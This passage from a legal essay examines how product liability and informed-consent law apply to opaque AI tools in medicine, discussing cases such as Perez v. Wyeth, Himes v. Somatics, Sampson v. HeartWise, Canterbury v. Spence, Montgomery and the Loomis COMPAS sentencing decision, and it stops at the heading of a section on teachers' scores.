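New Jersey added an exception for advertising. Women who had used Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant under the skin of the arm, said that Wyeth had promoted it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan* without mentioning any dangers. The state's supreme court had to assume this was true because there had been no trial. Justice O'Hern (1999), in *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al*, drew on work by the law scholar Lars Noah to identify four reasons for the doctrine. Courts did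 not want to undermine patients' trust in their doctors, the law had once seen little need for the patient's own informed choice, makers could not easily reach patients, and the subject was complicated.

O'Hern thought consumer advertising removed all of these reasons except possibly complexity. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on it in 1998, so they could evidently reach patients. Doctors had less time to talk, and only a third of the 1,000 patients in a 1997 FDA survey had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects of drugs they were taking. The court held that a maker who advertises to patients must warn them too, although a warning that complies with FDA rules is presumed adequate. Justice Pollock dissented because he believed New Jersey's legislature had already adopted the doctrine by statute.

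West Virginia's highest court went further in *Karl* and declined to adopt the doctrine at all. Nancy Gellner died in 1999, three days after she began taking Propulsid, which her doctor had prescribed. The maker, Janssen, told the West Virginia Supreme Court (2007) that it had warned the doctor adequately, and that he should not have prescribed the drug to her given her medical conditions and other medicines. Davis called the justifications for the doctrine "largely outdated and unpersuasive", mainly because of advertising and the internet. But the Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* points out that advertising was not at issue in Gellner's case. It adds that no other jurisdiction had followed New Jersey in the eight years between the two states' decisions.

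Justice Maynard (2007), in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation*, agreed with Davis for a different reason: if a heavily advertised drug injured a patient, the doctrine would keep the patient's small-town doctor in the lawsuit but release the manufacturer. A dissenting justice of the West Virginia Supreme Court defended the doctrine, with the Restatement's exceptions, as reasonable and well recognised.

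The legislature overruled *Karl* in 2016, which made West Virginia the 38th state to adopt the doctrine by the count in the Washington Legal Foundation's *Update West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2016). Such counts vary with the weight given to lower courts and to federal judges' predictions. Davis found only 22 states in 2007, when others had counted as many as 48. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §55-7-30*, a patient must prove that the maker acted unreasonably in failing to warn providers who can reduce the risk. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the statute follows the Restatement but leaves out its exceptions. A West Virginia patient whose doctor could not check an AI system might therefore be unable to argue that the maker should have warned him directly.

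The Washington Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. A man had suffered serious complications after a surgeon removed his prostate with the da Vinci robot. The maker argued that warning the surgeon was enough. The court disagreed because the hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. This reasoning suits AI well, because a hospital that is warned can test the software, restrict its use or refuse to buy it, which a single doctor usually cannot do.

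### Himes v. Somatics

A patient who sues a maker over a poor warning must prove that a better one would have prevented her injury. The California Supreme Court considered how she can do this in a case about electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors induce a seizure by passing a brief electric current through the patient's head. Michelle Himes was hospitalized several times with severe depression, which worsened despite at least nine drugs. Her doctor, Raymond Fidaleo, gave her ECT 26 times. Himes says she was told only about short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and amnesia. She sued Somatics, the maker of the device, for failing to warn Fidaleo of these risks.

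Somatics asked the federal trial court to dismiss the case even if its device had caused the injuries and its warning was inadequate. Fidaleo had testified that he would still have recommended ECT if he had known of the risk, so Somatics argued that a stronger warning would have changed nothing. The trial court agreed. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit also found that Fidaleo would not have changed his recommendation, but it thought he might have passed the warning on to Himes. It therefore asked California's highest court whether she had to prove that the doctor would have decided differently, or only that a prudent patient would have.

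Justice Groban (2024) wrote for a unanimous court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* that a patient can prove causation in either of two ways. She can show that a proper warning would have stopped her doctor from prescribing the treatment. Or she can show that the doctor would have passed the warning on, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment even though the doctor still recommended it. Groban reasoned that consent law leaves it to the patient to weigh the risks against her own hopes and fears, and that an informed consent rule would be unnecessary if only the doctor's decision counted.

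Himes wanted the court to rely on her own testimony that she would have refused. Groban rejected this because an injured patient judges with hindsight, and asked instead what a prudent person in the patient's circumstances would have done. He gave the example of a man with paraplegia who depended on his arms to move about and might reasonably have refused a shoulder procedure if he had known it could tear his rotator cuff. A court should also consider how serious the patient's condition was, whether the treatment was new or established, what alternatives remained, and how much benefit the patient could expect. Groban conceded that a prudent person would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that her doctor thought necessary to save her life, and left the federal courts to decide whether Himes's was such a case.

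The decision did not entitle patients to a warning directly from the maker. If a California maker fails to warn the doctor, the patient may sue over that failure, but she cannot argue that the maker should have warned her instead. If the maker warns the doctor properly and the doctor does not tell the patient, she can sue only the doctor.

Boranian (2024), a defence lawyer writing on a blog about drug and device litigation, welcomed the court's refusal to create new exceptions but predicted that the test for causation would invite speculation. Wisner Baum, the firm that represented Himes, called the ruling a victory for patient autonomy. Boranian is right that a jury will have to imagine a conversation that never took place. But a test that looks only at the doctor's decision also requires a guess about what he would have done, and he has a reason to say that his original advice was sound.

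### A maker that discloses only that its system is opaque

Suppose the maker of the software in the prostate case tells doctors only that nobody can inspect the reasons for its recommendations. The patient has the operation, becomes incontinent, and sues the maker in California. A court would first have to decide whether the doctrine applies, since it covers prescription drugs and many medical devices, but this software only gave advice. Even if the doctrine doesn't apply, the maker might only have to warn the doctor, because makers of ordinary products have to warn the end user, and the end user of treatment-planning software is arguably the doctor.

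The maker's statement would probably not protect it if the maker knew of a more specific danger. California requires makers to warn of risks that are more than negligible and that doctors do not generally know about. Many doctors already know that AI systems can be opaque, but unless the maker tells them, they cannot know that the software recommended surgery too readily for men with small tumours in the maker's own tests.

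If the maker withheld that result, the patient could try to prove that his doctor would have recommended surveillance had she known about it. He has a better chance than Himes did, because his doctor based her recommendation on the software's analysis, and a warning about the software would have undermined her reason for recommending surgery. Fidaleo's opinion of ECT did not come from the ECT machine. If the patient's doctor testifies that she would have recommended surgery even without the software's analysis, he faces the same difficulty as Himes.

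The patient could then argue that his doctor would have told him about the test result and that a prudent man would have refused the operation. Groban's factors mostly help him. Surveillance is an established alternative, he still has other options, unlike Himes, and the operation may do little for a man with a small tumour. His main problem is that his doctor never mentioned the software. The maker can argue that a doctor who did not tell her patient about the system would not have told him about its faults either. If doctors customarily say nothing about AI, that custom could protect its makers from this kind of claim.

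If the maker had no bad test results and failed to disclose only that the system was opaque, the patient would have a weak case. His doctor could see that the software gave no reasons, and she followed its advice anyway. A prudent patient has little reason to refuse surgery his doctor recommends just because nobody can see why a computer agreed with her. He would have more reason to refuse if he heard that nobody had tested the system on men like him.

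California's strict liability rule requires a maker to warn of risks that were known or "knowable" in light of the best scientific knowledge available when it made and distributed the product. Testing on past cases can reveal many of an opaque system's errors, so a maker that had not tested its system would have a poor excuse if it claimed that opacity kept it from knowing about a fault.

### A normal report before a death

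Software played a larger part in an Alabama case. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died the previous December of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests on each patient and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software compared them with set protocols and labelled each result normal or abnormal.

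The ultrasound of Sampson's left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, was labeled "normal". In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with him and, according to his mother, gave him a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died on October 5. A private autopsy found that he had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition. The Alabama Supreme Court's account is in FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*.

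According to a footnote in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, one of the clinic's doctors testified that no one interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died and that he did not believe HeartWise ever received it. HeartWise employed no doctor to review results because it regarded that as the clinic's job. It compared its software to an X-ray machine, whose output a doctor must interpret, but unlike an X-ray machine, the software labeled results "normal".

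Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise. In May 2023 the court rejected her negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons. The licence required HeartWise to supply the software, enter the data correctly and send back the report, while the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Alicia had accused HeartWise of misreading the scans and failing to diagnose the condition, but that was the doctors' work. She had not alleged, and her experts gave no evidence, that HeartWise entered the data wrongly, used inaccurate protocols or designed the programme negligently. Her own cardiologist said that the programme was meant for people in their fifties, and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29. She had also conceded that Alabama's medical liability statute, which governs claims about medical care, did not apply to HeartWise.

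The licence alone might not have protected HeartWise from liability. The judges agreed with Alicia that a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and they said HeartWise was responsible for accurate data entry and accurate protocols. A family with evidence that the protocols were wrong might have got further with its claim.

The fraud claim against HeartWise survived because of the company's advertising. HeartWise claimed in its brochure that its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the company's website together before making their appointments. Her evidence was somewhat contradictory, because she also thought he would have gone on the recommendation of his sister, a nurse. But the court held that a jury could find he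 had relied on the website. It did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused his death, because the defendants had not raised these points in the lower court. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson saw its HeartWise sign only after he arrived for his appointment. The negligence claims against the clinic and doctors went back to the trial court because those defendants had never asked it to dismiss them.

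The court applied ordinary negligence and fraud law, not the learned intermediary doctrine. The case also did not raise the problem of opacity, because the software followed fixed protocols that an expert could have compared with accepted medical practice. A family suing over an opaque system would have no written rule to criticise, so they would have to show that the system missed too many people like Sampson. The developer would probably hold most of the evidence. A court might also give less weight to a clause that leaves the final decision to the clinic if the clinic cannot check the output. But a doctor's final authority can fail to provide a check even when the software is simple, since Sampson's clinic could have examined the ultrasound film and did not.

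The information Sampson needed had little to do with how the software worked. Alicia's family-medicine expert testified that patients would not realise that a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle leaves out other parts of the heart. The family may have thought that the tests ruled out the condition they feared. A sentence about what the programme could not detect and which ages it suited would have been more useful to them than an account of the protocols.

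### How the assumptions apply to AI

The law gives a doctor control over prescription drugs, but she may have much less control over AI that her hospital has built into its record system. *Taylor* suggests a partial answer: the maker can warn the institution that chose the AI. If a person takes medical advice directly from a chatbot, the better comparison is with over-the-counter drugs, for which Merrill expected the maker to warn the consumer.

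Doctors can understand a warning about an opaque system if it includes how often the system is wrong and for which patients. *Sterling* and *Davis* both concerned dangers that nobody could fully explain, and both courts still expected the maker to disclose them. With Aralen, the doctor could have watched for early signs of damage to her patient's eyes, but a patient whom an AI system wrongly reports as normal may have no symptoms until the disease progresses.

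O'Hern firmly rejected every reason for the doctrine except complexity. Noah pointed out that even the doctrine's critics did not want makers to warn only patients. Susan Casey, another legal writer whom O'Hern quotes, argued that drug companies could hardly call their drugs' risks too complicated for the public while advertising to it. A doctor may be no better than her patient at interpreting how an opaque AI reached its answer, but she still knows far more about the disease and the treatments, and can judge what an error would mean for him. That is a good reason to keep warning her, but it does not mean she can detect the error.

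The assumption that the doctor weighs the risk for each patient is the hardest to defend. The doctor in the prostate case can do some of this, because she understands both treatments. A primary care doctor who uses IDx-DR cannot judge whether it has read a photograph correctly. Her clinic partly resembles the one in West Yellowstone, where people received the product without anyone weighing its risks for them. She can still decide which patients to screen, and a specialist will examine those the software refers, but nobody routinely checks the patients it clears. For those patients, a court could reasonably find under the Restatement that the doctor was not in a position to reduce the risk, and that the maker should have warned the patient directly. Experiments are needed to measure how often doctors catch a system's errors when they are able to check, but judges have so far mostly assumed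 the answer.

The doctrine also depends on the doctor passing the warning on. O'Hern doubted that doctors did this reliably even for drugs, which they have a recognised duty to discuss. It is far less clear that they have a duty to mention software that helped them choose a treatment. If they have no such duty, a maker could meet its duty by warning the doctor, the doctor could lawfully say nothing, and the patient would have no claim against either for leaving him uninformed.

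## Court decisions on what the doctor must tell the patient

Whether a doctor must mention software that helped her choose a treatment depends on what courts count as material information. Courts have defined this mainly in lawsuits by patients who suffered a complication that nobody had told them about. No court appears to have ruled on a doctor who didn't tell a patient about using AI, so lawyers argue from older cases about operations, a difficult birth and inexperienced surgeons.

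### Paralysis, blindness and a difficult birth

The best-known American case is *Canterbury v Spence*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1972. A nineteen-year-old man with back pain had a laminectomy, an operation on the spine, and became paralysed afterwards. His surgeon, Dr Spence, testified that about one laminectomy in a hundred leads to paralysis, and that he thought it unwise to disclose this. The man's mother said that when she asked, Spence told her the operation was no more serious than any other.

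When *Canterbury* was decided, most American courts let medical custom determine what a doctor had to disclose. The judges rejected that rule because letting doctors choose how much a patient learned would weaken his right to decide. They held that a risk is material if a reasonable person, placed as the doctor knows or ought to know this patient is, would probably give it weight, alone or together with other risks, when deciding whether to go without the treatment.

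A doctor can therefore leave out dangers that most people already know about, such as infection after surgery, but may have to mention a very small chance of death or serious disability. Jurors can judge whether a risk would matter to a patient without hearing from medical experts. The court rejected a rule that would make doctors disclose whatever their own patient would find significant, because they would have to guess what that patient was thinking. About half the states still use the professional standard, though Cohen notes that the two standards can be hard to tell apart in practice.

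In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia found a way to take account of the individual patient. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. In 1984 a surgeon, Christopher Rogers, operated on that eye, and she developed an inflammation that destroyed the sight in her left eye, which happens in about one in 14,000 such operations. She had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications and had asked whether something could cover her good eye during surgery. But she never asked whether an operation on one eye could harm the other, and he did not tell her that it could.

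Some reputable doctors testified that they would have warned her, and others that they would not have. The court held that medical opinion could not settle the matter, and upheld an award of more than $800,000. It ruled that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, once warned, would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor "is or should reasonably be aware that the particular patient" would do so. Under the second part of the test, a doctor doesn't have to guess what a patient is thinking, but cannot ignore worries the patient has already expressed.

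The judges also distinguished valid consent from the duty to inform. A patient's consent to an operation is valid if she understands in broad terms what the surgeon will do. If he fails to mention a risk, she can sue him for negligence, but her consent is still valid. The judges disliked the phrase "informed consent" because it blurs this distinction. Under Australian law, the man with prostate cancer therefore consented to his operation, and any claim over the software would concern the advice he received.

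The UK Supreme Court adopted the Australian test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 percent chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not tell her about this risk because she believed most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did stick, and he suffered serious injuries.

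The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks in the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. Besides the probability of a complication, a court must consider how it would affect the patient's life, how much the expected benefit matters to the patient, and what the alternatives are. The doctor must also explain all this in a way the patient can understand, and does not fulfil this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information". By the same reasoning, giving the patient a page about the design of a neural network would not fulfil it.

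McLellan's reason for keeping quiet resembles Cohen's worry that patients who hear about the AI may distrust good advice and reject it, to their own harm. In both *Canterbury* and *Montgomery*, the judges allowed doctors to withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient, but not because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor favoured. If the use of AI is material, a doctor cannot justify not disclosing it by saying that patients would overreact.

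### Proving that the patient would have refused

To win in the United States, a patient must prove that his doctor left out something material, that the undisclosed risk occurred and injured him, and that he, or a prudent person in his position, would have decided differently after a proper warning. The claim fails if an exception applies, such as an emergency.

The *Canterbury* court asked what a prudent person would have decided, rather than relying on the patient's testimony, because hindsight can distort that testimony. The California court later did the same in *Himes v. Somatics*, for the same reason. The test makes these cases hard to win, since a prudent person usually accepts a treatment that a doctor recommends for a serious illness. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1988) applied it to a man who had taken the steroid prednisone without a warning about aseptic necrosis,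 the death of bone tissue. Even if that risk was material, he had to prove that a reasonable person who knew of it would have refused the drug.

Some disclosure claims never reach a jury. In *Flannery v. President of Georgetown College*, the patient had not been told that a nerve block could puncture the lining of the lung. The trial judge decided the disclosure claim himself, and the appeals court agreed with him. A dissenting judge thought there was enough evidence for jurors to consider whether a prudent person would have refused the nerve block.

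British and Australian judges look instead at what the actual patient would have done. Whitaker's constant questions helped her here. The High Court of Australia later explained in *Rosenberg v Percival* (2001) that causation was never seriously in doubt in her case, because the trial judge accepted that she would have refused the surgery. The Scottish courts did not believe Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean, but the Supreme Court reversed them, largely because McLellan had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for one. A doctor who testifies that she never mentions AI because her patients would refuse its advice could lose her case in the same way.

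### Who operated, and how experienced they were

The three leading cases were about the dangers of a treatment, so none of the judges had to decide whether a doctor should tell a patient how she arrived at her recommendation. On that question, Cohen turns to less typical American cases, in which patients complained that they had not known something about the person treating them.

Courts have been most willing to help patients who were operated on by a surgeon they had not agreed to. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man with kidney stones asked for Dr Pirozzi, whose name was on the consent form. Pirozzi's medical group decided shortly before each operation who would perform it, and two of his colleagues operated while he was off duty. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the man could sue the colleagues for battery, meaning an unauthorised touching, and Pirozzi for breaking his duty to operate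 in person. The court accepted that a patient may agree to any surgeon in a group, or to a supervised trainee, but only if he knows he is agreeing to that.

Doctors may also have to tell the patient if someone else will perform part of an operation. The Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled in *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017) that a surgeon needs the patient's consent before someone who is not a doctor performs significant parts of it. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), a Pennsylvania court let a patient sue because another doctor had begun his back operation before the chosen surgeon took over. The court treated this as battery, which allows a patient to recover a token sum even if unharmed.

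Patients have done worse in court when the surgeon they agreed to did operate but lacked experience. The main exception is *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), in which a woman became quadriplegic after surgery on an aneurysm at the base of the brain. She had asked the surgeon about his experience, and he said he had operated on comparable aneurysms "dozens" of times, but hers was of a more difficult kind than those he had treated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a reasonable patient would have considered his inexperience material, since it affected her chance of injury. Cohen finds it unclear whether she would have won if she had not asked.

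Most courts reject such claims because they consider only information about the procedure itself to be material. In *Whiteside v. Lukson* (1997), an appeals court in Washington State ruled that a surgeon's lack of experience with an operation was not a material fact. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court went further in *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), rejecting an informed consent claim even though the patient had asked about the surgeon's experience and received a misleading answer. The court suggested that she might sue for fraud instead.

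This majority rule is hard to defend on the reasonable-patient standard. If novices injure patients more often than experts do, a patient's risk depends on who operates. Using software that is less accurate for some patients than for others also affects a patient's risk. But lawyers who want doctors to disclose their use of AI still have to contend with the rule. A court that doesn't require a surgeon to disclose that he is new to an operation may not require a doctor to disclose that she consulted AI.

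A few decisions about equipment are more helpful to patients. In *DeGennaro v. Tandon* (2005), a Connecticut court found that a dentist should have disclosed that she was using unfamiliar equipment in an office not ready for business. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), a Utah hospital moved a badly injured child to another floor using a ventilator on trial from a salesman. The machine failed and the child died shortly afterwards. An appeals court held that a hospital that authorises unfamiliar equipment should have its own duty to obtain consent. This rule would suit AI well, since hospitals usually choose the software, but Cohen reports that other courts have made little use of the decision. A Pennsylvania court, by contrast, required no special consent for forceps during a delivery, because they were only a tool for providing care the patient had already accepted.

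### What influenced the doctor's judgement

*Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) is directly about a doctor's reasons. A doctor removed a patient's spleen without disclosing his plan to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal research or financial interests that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect their professional judgement. It reasoned that a patient would want to know if something other than his health had influenced the advice.

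*Moore* concerned a doctor's financial interest in his patient's spleen. Software has no such interest, and doctors normally consult it to help the patient. The case is a better precedent when a hospital adopts a system to save money and the system steers doctors towards cheaper treatment. Even then, the patient may lose. Some courts have let patients sue doctors who hid payments for limiting care, but Cohen thinks it would be an exaggeration to say that such claims ever became well established.

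The same California court was more cautious about medical statistics in *Arato v. Avedon* (1993). The family of a man who had died of pancreatic cancer argued that his doctors should have told him how few patients with the disease survive. The court declined to require doctors to volunteer life-expectancy figures and left it to juries to decide whether the disclosure as a whole was adequate. A doctor could cite this decision if a patient complained that she had not told him an AI system's error rate, but it would not fully protect her, because a jury might still find that a reasonable patient needed the figure to weigh her advice.

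### Cohen's conclusion and his exceptions

Cohen concludes that doctors will usually not violate US informed consent law by failing to disclose that they used AI in forming a recommendation. Under the professional standard, a patient would have to show that reasonable doctors disclose it. Few doctors did in 2020, when using AI this way was new, and Cohen's impression is that they seldom mention ordinary computer decision aids either. Under the reasonable-patient standard, he thinks a court would probably treat the software as one more influence on the doctor's advice, like lectures she attended or patients she treated in the past.

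He tests this conclusion by adapting the cases about substituted surgeons. Suppose a patient goes to a renowned diagnostician, but a junior colleague makes the diagnosis and nobody tells the patient. Cohen thinks the patient might have a claim, and that the comparison with AI becomes more persuasive the more automatically the doctor adopts its output. But *Perna* and *Hurley* were about who operated on the patient, and a doctor who takes advice from a machine and then operates herself has not sent a substitute.

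Cohen allows several exceptions in which a patient would have a better case, though still a difficult one:

- The patient asks what the recommendation was based on and the doctor misleads him.
- The system effectively makes the decision, or has a central role in it.
- The system serves a goal that may conflict with the patient's interests, such as cutting costs.
- The doctor lacks good grounds to believe that the system reaches good decisions.

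Because of his comparison with aspirin, Cohen doubts that a doctor has to disclose opacity as such. Opacity matters more when the doctor has no other reason to trust the system, such as FDA review or a clinical trial. He also sees a drawback in using consent law to make sure that somebody tests medical AI, since a legislature could simply require the tests.

The exception for patients who ask is of limited use because a patient may not know there is anything to ask about. In *Montgomery*, the judges quoted Lord Justice Sedley's earlier remark that there is "something unreal" about expecting such a patient to ask questions. A patient who has never heard that his doctor uses AI is in this position.

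Five years after Cohen's article, the law had hardly changed. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said that there was little case law and that US doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases, except when a patient asks directly or the AI's role is material to a decision about surgery or treatment. She thinks doctors have an ethical reason to explain more when AI has more influence on their decision. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, give the same account of the law and cite Cohen for it, so their view and Cohen's do not independently confirm each other. They add that a doctor who has no legal duty to discuss a tool's risks has less incentive to learn about them, and may then be unable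 to answer a patient who asks.

Lee Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, disagrees about what *Canterbury* requires. Rodriguez argues that a machine's judgement is itself a material fact, because courts already care who makes a medical decision when a hospital substitutes a surgeon, uses trainees or sends a scan elsewhere to be read. The article's proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule would require doctors to acknowledge AI that takes a meaningful part in the judgement, but not to explain how it works. The article opens with a doctor who tells a patient that her MRI scan shows no tumour, without mentioning that an algorithm ruled it out. Rodriguez concedes that current law would not have required anyone to tell her about the algorithm.

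The argument is strongest in cases like that one, where the patient thinks a doctor read the scan and none did. It is less convincing where the doctor has also formed a view, because the patient then gets the human judgement he expects. The cases about inexperienced surgeons also count against it, because in them many courts did not treat every fact about the decision-maker as material.

English law may be more favourable to patients. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that patients should know when AI plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis or treatment, particularly if it largely replaces the doctor's judgement or makes up for her lack of expertise. If a system is known to work less well for one group, the higher risk of misdiagnosis may be material under *Montgomery* for a patient in that group. Berz sees less reason to require disclosure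 when nobody has tested the system on the group and no weakness is known.

The first claim about subgroups follows naturally from *Montgomery*, because a higher risk of error is a risk to the patient and the doctor can describe it in a sentence. The distinction between a known weakness and a missing test is harder to accept, because a hospital that ran no tests would have less to disclose than one that tested carefully and found a problem, even though patients at the first hospital would have more reason to want to know.

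### The prostate case with and without the doctor's own reasons

Suppose the doctor in the prostate case weighs the man's age and tumour size herself, decides on surgery, and then finds that the software recommends it too. Under the professional standard, she has no duty to tell him about the software's recommendation unless reasonable doctors would. Under *Canterbury* she probably has no duty either, since a reasonable patient cares about incontinence, impotence and the chance of a cure, and the recommendation changes none of them. The patient would also struggle to prove causation, because few prudent people would refuse an operation on learning that software had also recommended it.

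The Australian and British test could lead to a different answer if the man had told her that he did not want AI involved in his care, because she would then know that he attached significance to it. But a court would first have to accept that consulting the software was a risk of the treatment, which is doubtful when it made no difference to her advice. In Australia, she would have to answer truthfully if he asked whether she had used AI. In Pennsylvania, after *Duttry*, he might have to sue for fraud if she lied.

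The doctor has to tell the patient about active surveillance, whatever she says about the software. Courts in all three countries, including at least the US states that use the reasonable-patient standard, expect doctors to discuss reasonable alternatives. Cohen does not mention whether she told him. If she didn't, he has an ordinary claim that is much easier to prove than one about AI.

Now suppose she has no view of her own and recommends surgery only because the software did. If good trials show that its recommendations lead to better results for men like him, she has the good grounds that Cohen asks for, and an American court would probably not require her to tell him about the software. Berz's reading of English law suggests that she would have to tell him, because the software has replaced her judgement. That seems the better answer for a choice between surgery and surveillance, since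 a man who knew that she had not thought about his case herself could ask another doctor.

If the doctor also has no evidence that the system works, her case falls under the exception for which Cohen thinks the reasons to disclose are strongest. A reasonable patient would surely want to know that neither his doctor nor anyone she relies on has good grounds for the advice. A claim in an American court would still face two obstacles.

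One requirement is that the undisclosed risk must have occurred. The man became incontinent, but his doctor had warned him that this could happen. He would have to argue that she failed to warn him of a different risk, namely that the system might send him for an unnecessary operation, and then prove that surveillance would have suited him better. He could prove this without explaining the software's error, because another specialist could review his records and testify that surveillance was the more sensible choice.

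The other obstacle is causation. A prudent man who heard that his doctor could neither explain nor vouch for the recommendation would probably seek a second opinion. If most specialists would also have advised surgery, the prudent man would have had the operation anyway, and the patient loses his case. If specialists were divided, a jury could find that a prudent man would have chosen surveillance and kept surgery for later. A court in England or Australia would consider what the patient himself would probably have chosen, so it would help him if he had said before the operation that continence mattered more to him than a few extra years.

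He also has to discover that the doctor used AI at all. Patients usually learn of an undisclosed surgical risk when it injures them, but a patient cannot tell from his incontinence that a computer recommended the operation. If the hospital kept no record of the system's output, he may have trouble proving what it was. Berz argues that English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve information within its control, so that the party does not benefit in court from opacity.

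Cohen suspects that some of our unease about a doctor who recommends surgery without thinking about it concerns malpractice, the careless choice of a treatment, rather than what she disclosed. Her patient could sue her for malpractice, but surgery and surveillance are both accepted treatments for prostate cancer, and she could call competent colleagues to testify that they would have recommended surgery for him too. If the jury believed them, his malpractice claim would fail, and he could complain only that she did not tell him she had given the choice no thought.

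## Court decisions on judges, employers and lenders who relied on scores they could not inspect

A doctor who passes on a computer's recommendation without thinking about it still signs the notes, so the record shows a human decision. Courts have had to rule on how much this kind of human approval counts in cases outside medicine. Those cases involved a convicted man, schoolteachers, job seekers, and consumers who wanted a loan or a phone contract. Most of them had not agreed to let software assess them, so their main protection was that the judge, employer or lender who received the score could, at least in theory, disregard it.

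### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, Judge Scott Horne received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. COMPAS rates offenders from one to ten on three kinds of risk, and Loomis scored high on all three. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and gave him prison terms totaling six years.

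Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, keeps secret how the program weighs the facts about an offender. Eric Loomis argued on appeal that he could not challenge his score without knowing how the program had produced it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and could argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong.

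The justices added that Horne and Loomis had the same copy of the assessment. That distinguishes the case from earlier ones in which a judge relied on a report the defendant never saw. But it also means that Horne, who was supposed to catch a bad score, knew no more about it than Loomis did. David Thompson, an expert for the defence, had testified that a judge could not tell whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

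Wisconsin judges may still use COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may not treat the score as decisive when judging whether an offender can live safely in the community, and they must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it, because reliance would violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

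### Whether a caution helps a judge who cannot see the method

The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to include five written cautions: the tool's maker keeps its method secret; the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals; some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk; nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population; and its developers meant it for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

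The caution about the tool's purpose is useful because a judge who knows that COMPAS was made for planning treatment and supervision has a clear reason not to use it to set a prison term. The other cautions mostly give her reason to trust the score less, without indicating how much less. If a Black defendant scores eight out of ten, she knows that the score may be too high, but not whether it is wrong in this case or whether a fairer score would be seven or four.

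It would help her more to know how many Wisconsin defendants with a score of eight went on to commit another crime, counted separately for Black and white defendants. Wisconsin had not completed a validation study, and the results from other states conflicted. A New York study found the accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study rated the general scale acceptable but not the scale for violence.

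Horne had not seen the cautions, because the court had not yet written them. The justices thought this did no harm, since Horne said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. Courts are more sceptical of patients. The judges in *Canterbury* and *Himes* would not take a patient's own word, given with hindsight, for what she would have decided. A judge whose sentence is under appeal also has a reason to believe he would have imposed it anyway. But Loomis's lawyer gave the justices some support by conceding that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

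Horne also said the high scores reinforced what he had already concluded from Loomis's history. But according to Northpointe's guide, the scores are based largely on criminal history. They may mostly have reflected facts that Horne had already counted, and without knowing the weights he could not tell how much new information they added. A doctor has the same problem when she cannot tell whether a screening tool's result already reflects a patient's symptom.

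Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the decision, wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the program works and got few answers, yet they denied Northpointe's request to file a brief. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also cited research by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which a model that used only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that is right, a model simple enough for Loomis to check would have been just as accurate.

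### Teachers who could not check their scores

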